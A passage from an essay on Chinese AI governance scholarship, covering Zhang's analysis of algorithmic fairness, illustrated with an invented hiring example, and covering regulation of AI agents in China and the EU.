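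The inclusive order now has an institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. China proposed it in 2025, and Chinese lawmakers ratified the founding agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Zhang was clearly right about China's ambitions, and Beijing Review's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) is further evidence of them. Neither the organization nor the standards show that poorer countries have more say or that their workers are better off. In May 2026, the leaders of the two largest AI powers also agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Such talks could make everyone safer, but they exclude other countries.

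### Fairness between people and between groups

Zhang's 2024 paper in *中外法学* examines one of the three aims, algorithmic fairness, in detail. In the abstract, Zhang classifies fairness by who is affected (individuals or groups) and by stage in the life of the technology (the start, the process or the outcome). Individual fairness usually means treating similar people similarly, while group fairness usually means that a chosen statistic, such as the share of applicants hired, is about equal across groups.

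These two can conflict. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a company has 70 jobs and 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. A program scores them:

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 20 |
| 70 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 20 | 50 |

If the company hires everyone who scored 80, it treats equal scores equally, but it hires 50% of group A and only 20% of group B. Group B's rate is two-fifths of group A's, below the four-fifths that American regulators use as a warning threshold. To equalise the rates, the company would hire 35 people from each group. It would reject 15 people from group A who scored 80 and hire 15 from group B who scored 70. With these scores, no choice of 70 people can satisfy both standards.

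Now suppose the 30 people in group B with a score of 70 each lost ten points for a career break that has no bearing on the job. Without the deduction, 50 people in each group score 80. A random draw among those 100 would fill about 35 jobs from each group, and the conflict nearly disappears. Even a perfectly consistent process would not reveal whether an unequal outcome comes from an unfair measure at the start, which the company should fix, or from a real difference in qualifications, which leaves it with a harder choice.

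Zhang finds that Chinese fairness rules are poorly systematised, hard to apply and unbalanced between the different kinds of fairness. They also lack tools for governing fairness and have gaps in their coverage of both general-purpose and specialised AI. The poor systematisation shows in the characteristics each law lists. The Employment Promotion Law lists ethnicity, race, sex and religious belief, while the Interim Measures add age, occupation and health, among others. The pricing rule in article 24 of the personal information law lists none. None of these laws specifies whether a rate of 20% against 50% at the hiring company is discrimination.

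Her remedy starts from non-discrimination as a minimum standard. She would add a list of protected characteristics that changes over time and differs as needed, a consistent and predictable test for discrimination, and impact assessments that examine necessity as well as legality. In the hiring case, an assessor would ask whether the company needs to penalise career breaks at all, even if no law forbids it. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because it would catch the problem before anyone applied. The flexible list is riskier. It can cover new kinds of unfairness, but companies can't easily test for a characteristic that regulators add after the program is in use, so the flexibility conflicts with the predictability she also wants.

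Non-discrimination alone doesn't determine which of the two ways of filling the 70 jobs to choose. Li Dan (2021), in *算法歧视消费者*, had tried to combine individual fairness with just outcomes in consumer cases. Mao Junxiang and Guo Min (2026) go further in *迈向算法正义*, tracing algorithmic discrimination to past and present social inequality. They want algorithms to take protected characteristics into account and lawmakers to address the question of preferential treatment for disadvantaged groups. Their reasoning could support hiring the 15 people from group B even if the scores were accurate. The 15 rejected applicants from group A would reasonably call that discrimination, and a predictable test would have to determine whether they were right.

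### AI agents and Zhang's later work

Zhang's only confirmed publication from 2025 or 2026 is her *Global Times* commentary. In it, she calls for combining hard and soft law, which continues the mixed methods of governance-type regulation. She may also have written three other papers in 2023 and 2024, but no confirmed record of them has been found: *面向产业链的治理* (on governing the industrial chain), *生成式人工智能的数据风险与治理路径* (on data risks), and *论人工智能体的模块化治理* (on the modular governance of AI agents).

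In 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued China's first policy document on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as booking tickets or operating equipment. *为何要给"会干活的AI"立规矩* (2026), a commentary on the *Global Times* site, explains that agents need extensive access to computers and other resources, so their errors can do more damage than a wrong answer. The policy document calls for safety limits, technical standards and industry self-discipline, a combination that would be familiar to Zhang.

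Europe again faces the problem Zhang described in 2023, this time with AI agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the EU's AI Act, written before agents became widespread, fits them poorly. They examine who must monitor and enforce the rules, how far the Act relies on industry self-regulation, and how much money and staff governments provide. If the bank's model can also freeze accounts and move money, an explanation afterwards may come too late. Someone must be able to stop the model before it acts, which is what "controllable" means in Zhang's commentary.
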